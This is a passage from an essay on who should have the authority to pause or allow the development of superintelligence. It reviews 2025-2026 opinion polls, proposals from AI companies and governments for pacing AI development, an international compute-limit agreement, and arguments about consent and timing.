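Public buy-in is easier to measure, but a poll only measures whether people think a decision is legitimate and does not authorize it. The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify whether buy-in requires a poll, a parliamentary vote or a referendum, or in which countries. A signatory argues in *The Perpetual Technological Cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. By that reasoning, approval by Americans, about 4% of the world's population, would not be enough.

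Buy-in would also have to last. If one year of favourable opinion were enough to lift the ban permanently, supporters of superintelligence could wait for such a year, as supporters of any irreversible option can when the vote is repeated. Requiring two favourable votes several years apart would make a temporary shift in opinion less likely to decide the matter.

### Whether the public wants safety or a say

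The institute released the statement with a poll of 2,000 US adults, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes. The poll ran online from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

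| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Nobody should develop it until it is shown to be safe and controllable | About 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Companies should develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The much-quoted 64% combines the top two rows. The press release describes the whole group as wanting scientific agreement on safety first, although nearly half of them said "never". It also reports that only 5% support the "status quo of unregulated development". According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), these 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". About 11% more accepted normal business processes, which also fairly describes the status quo.

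The 64% are mainly demanding safety or refusing outright, not asking for a vote. When the pollsters asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations ranked highest, followed by technology companies in fourth place. The statement requires the public's buy-in, but the public seems fairly willing to leave the decision to experts and officials.

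Other answers in the poll are hard to reconcile. In separate questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both, although a pause would stop the development that the first option allows.

Two American polls from 2026 included more specific questions. *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

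| Month | Position | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February** | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety, with strong public support | 69% | 9% |
| **February** | Require democratic support for decisions on AI's role in work, society and civic life | 66% | 10% |
| **June** | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 8% |
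| **June** | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| **June** | A ban on more powerful AI, rather than mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The February question on democratic support is the best evidence that Americans want a say as well as safety, but pollsters asked only whether people agreed with an attractive principle and mentioned no drawbacks. On another question in that poll, which included a counterargument, 69% preferred a statement that the public should guide big decisions about AI, and 16% preferred one that warned against punishing large companies. But the more popular statement also opposed monopolies and favoured sharing AI's benefits, so the result doesn't show which part people liked.

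In the June results, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. The ban won easily against no rules but lost by three to one against mandatory standards. However, it covered any system more powerful than today's, so a voter could reject it and still want to prohibit superintelligence.

Americans do not agree on who should run advanced AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate it. The most common answer was "none of the above". Partnerships between countries, or between government and business, were the most popular of the named institutions. The list of answers did not include a public vote or a citizens' assembly, so the survey did not measure how many people would have preferred one.

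### Who could stop the companies

Companies currently decide mostly for themselves whether to train a more capable model, though officials sometimes intervene before the public can use it. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it because of US officials' concerns.

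The European Union has broader legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Losing European customers would hurt a company but would not physically prevent it from training a model elsewhere, such as in Texas.

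In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. The letter leaves open who would decide whether to slow down.

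In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower AI improvement so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

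OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They want limits even on well-behaved AI because, they say, something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

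Someone has to measure how close an AI model is to a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If the companies choose the measure, they also influence when the limit applies to them.

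World leaders discussed the problem at the United Nations in September. Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release.

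| Arrangement or proposal | Who would hold the power to stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| **US practice in 2026** | The company, and federal officials in some cases | Officials have mostly acted after training |
| **EU law** | The European Commission | It reaches the European market only |
| **Employees' letter** | Nobody yet | It asks for tools and leaves their use open |
| **Amodei's plan** | A government, advised by expert evaluators | It needs legislation |
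| **Altman and Brockman's limits** | The companies that agree to them | A company can stay out |
| **The 22-country declaration** | Nobody | The United States rejects an international scheme |
| **Aguirre's licences** | Each government | A company could move to a country without them |
| **Statement on Superintelligence** | Scientists and the public, separately | It names nobody to judge either |

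Only the Statement on Superintelligence gives the public a power to stop the development of superintelligence that does not depend on its government. The companies need little authority to set limits for themselves, just as the microbiologists of 1974 needed nobody's permission to suspend their experiments. But raising a limit permits a riskier system than before, and the companies cannot authorize that on everyone's behalf by agreeing among themselves.

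### Rules written by the companies

Much of the discussion of limits has so far taken place among insiders. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes debates on the idea at a Berkeley conference for AI executives, non-profit leaders, officials and a few journalists. Critics suspect that insiders will write rules that suit themselves. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) notes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the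 race.

Some rules could plausibly favor large companies. If testing costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.5% of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of $100 million spends half. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would avoid this. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would, if anything, hurt the leading company most, because rivals could use the time to catch up.

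A company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine the rule closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is a bad one. A legislature can hear the company's rivals and critics, change the proposal and pass it, and the law then rests on the legislature's authority. In the February poll, 72% agreed that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them.

### Lives lost while people decide

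Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and many people have similar reasons to want AI soon. In his work on timing, Bostrom uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of humanity. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, and only people alive today count, delaying it by a year is worthwhile only if the delay lowers the chance that it kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

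That bar is easy to meet if the risk is 10% and research is reducing it quickly, but hard to meet if the year is spent on hearings that make nothing safer. Authorization need not take extra time, though. Parliaments could debate the question while researchers are still working on safety, just as governments could negotiate over gene drives before one is ready.

People also differ in how much they gain from waiting. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and waiting five years cuts this to 5%. An 80-year-old with a 30% chance of dying in the meantime has an 80% chance of living to benefit if the launch happens now and a 66.5% chance if it happens in five years. For a 20-year-old with a 0.5% chance of dying in the meantime, the figures are 80% and 94.5%. The two would disagree about when to launch even if they had the same accurate estimates of the risk, so the calculation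 can inform a vote on timing but cannot replace it.

### Rivals who will not wait

The employees' letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Amodei warns that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

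The risk that a rival will go ahead is a serious argument against stopping alone. Suppose a careful American company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a less careful rival has a 20% chance. Stopping would reduce the danger only if the rival were less than 50% likely to go ahead, and would increase it if the rival were nearly certain to.

But these probabilities are uncertain, and a company that wants to build has an incentive to exaggerate both its own care and its rival's determination, so someone else should judge the probabilities. The argument also supports joint limits that each side can verify, and Landemore and Tang proposed their global assembly for that purpose. Even if racing is the safer choice, a legislature could authorize it openly.

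Public support for leading in AI can coexist with support for holding back. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, 72% of respondents rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 78% did the same for safety monitoring and oversight of the most capable systems. At least half of respondents must have rated both that highly.

### Using AI and agreeing to superintelligence

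Defenders of AI companies could argue that the public has already consented by using AI. People use chatbots voluntarily and can stop at any time. If millions of them keep choosing more capable models, those choices may be better evidence of what they want than their answers to polls.

People's choice to use today's AI products is good evidence that they find them useful, but little evidence of whether they support building superintelligence. Using a product does not mean agreeing to everything its maker may build later. In the Bryson Gillette poll, most people who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions had used AI tools, and only 27% never had.

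Individual use of AI also fails the test for consent, because a person cannot stop its development by refusing to use it, and refusing may become impractical. A translator whose competitors all use AI may have to use it to keep earning a living, and that dependence should not be treated as permission to develop it.

### Who would enforce a halt

Stopping every company in the world would take a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have designed an agreement that shows how much. The United States and China would lead it and would initially make up the council that governs it. The agreement would work in four main ways:

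1. It would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴.
2. Governments would locate AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
3. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help detect secret projects.
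4. Governments would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier.

The research ban matters because better methods achieve more with the same computing power. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now would match one of about 8 × 10²⁵ today, and the limit would lose most of its effect. But banning research is the most intrusive part of the plan, because governments would police ideas as well as computers.

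Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarian power, though they think the present race creates a greater risk. Their comparison is reasonable, because a company or state that controlled a superintelligence might escape all restraint. But the agreement could last for decades, which is too long for an emergency power. The two founding countries have about a fifth of the world's people, and one of them does not hold competitive national elections. The halt would be easier to justify with regular votes on renewing it and council seats for other countries, though Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

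### A public decision at each limit

Most proposals for slowing AI aim only to protect or persuade the public. Level 4 of the scale of democratic control by Ovadya and colleagues could let the public decide, because an organization at that level commits in advance to a binding public process that begins automatically when a certain condition is met, such as a plan to deploy a new model. If companies adopted Altman and Brockman's limits with this commitment, reaching a limit would trigger a public decision that no company could cancel or overrule.

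Ovadya and colleagues also allow for binding decisions that expire after a set period, such as two years. An expiring permission would suit a model that people can still switch off, but it would not protect them once they had lost control. The public would therefore have to decide before the step that might end human control, even if experts were unsure which step that was.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding democratic process can commit everyone to a poor decision if its participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. They therefore separately grade the quality of a process, the organization's ability to bind itself and public trust. An AI company may find binding itself the hardest, because its owners could abandon a promise when a rival pulls ahead. A law could hold every company in a country to the same promise, but people in other countries would still need to make their own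 decision.
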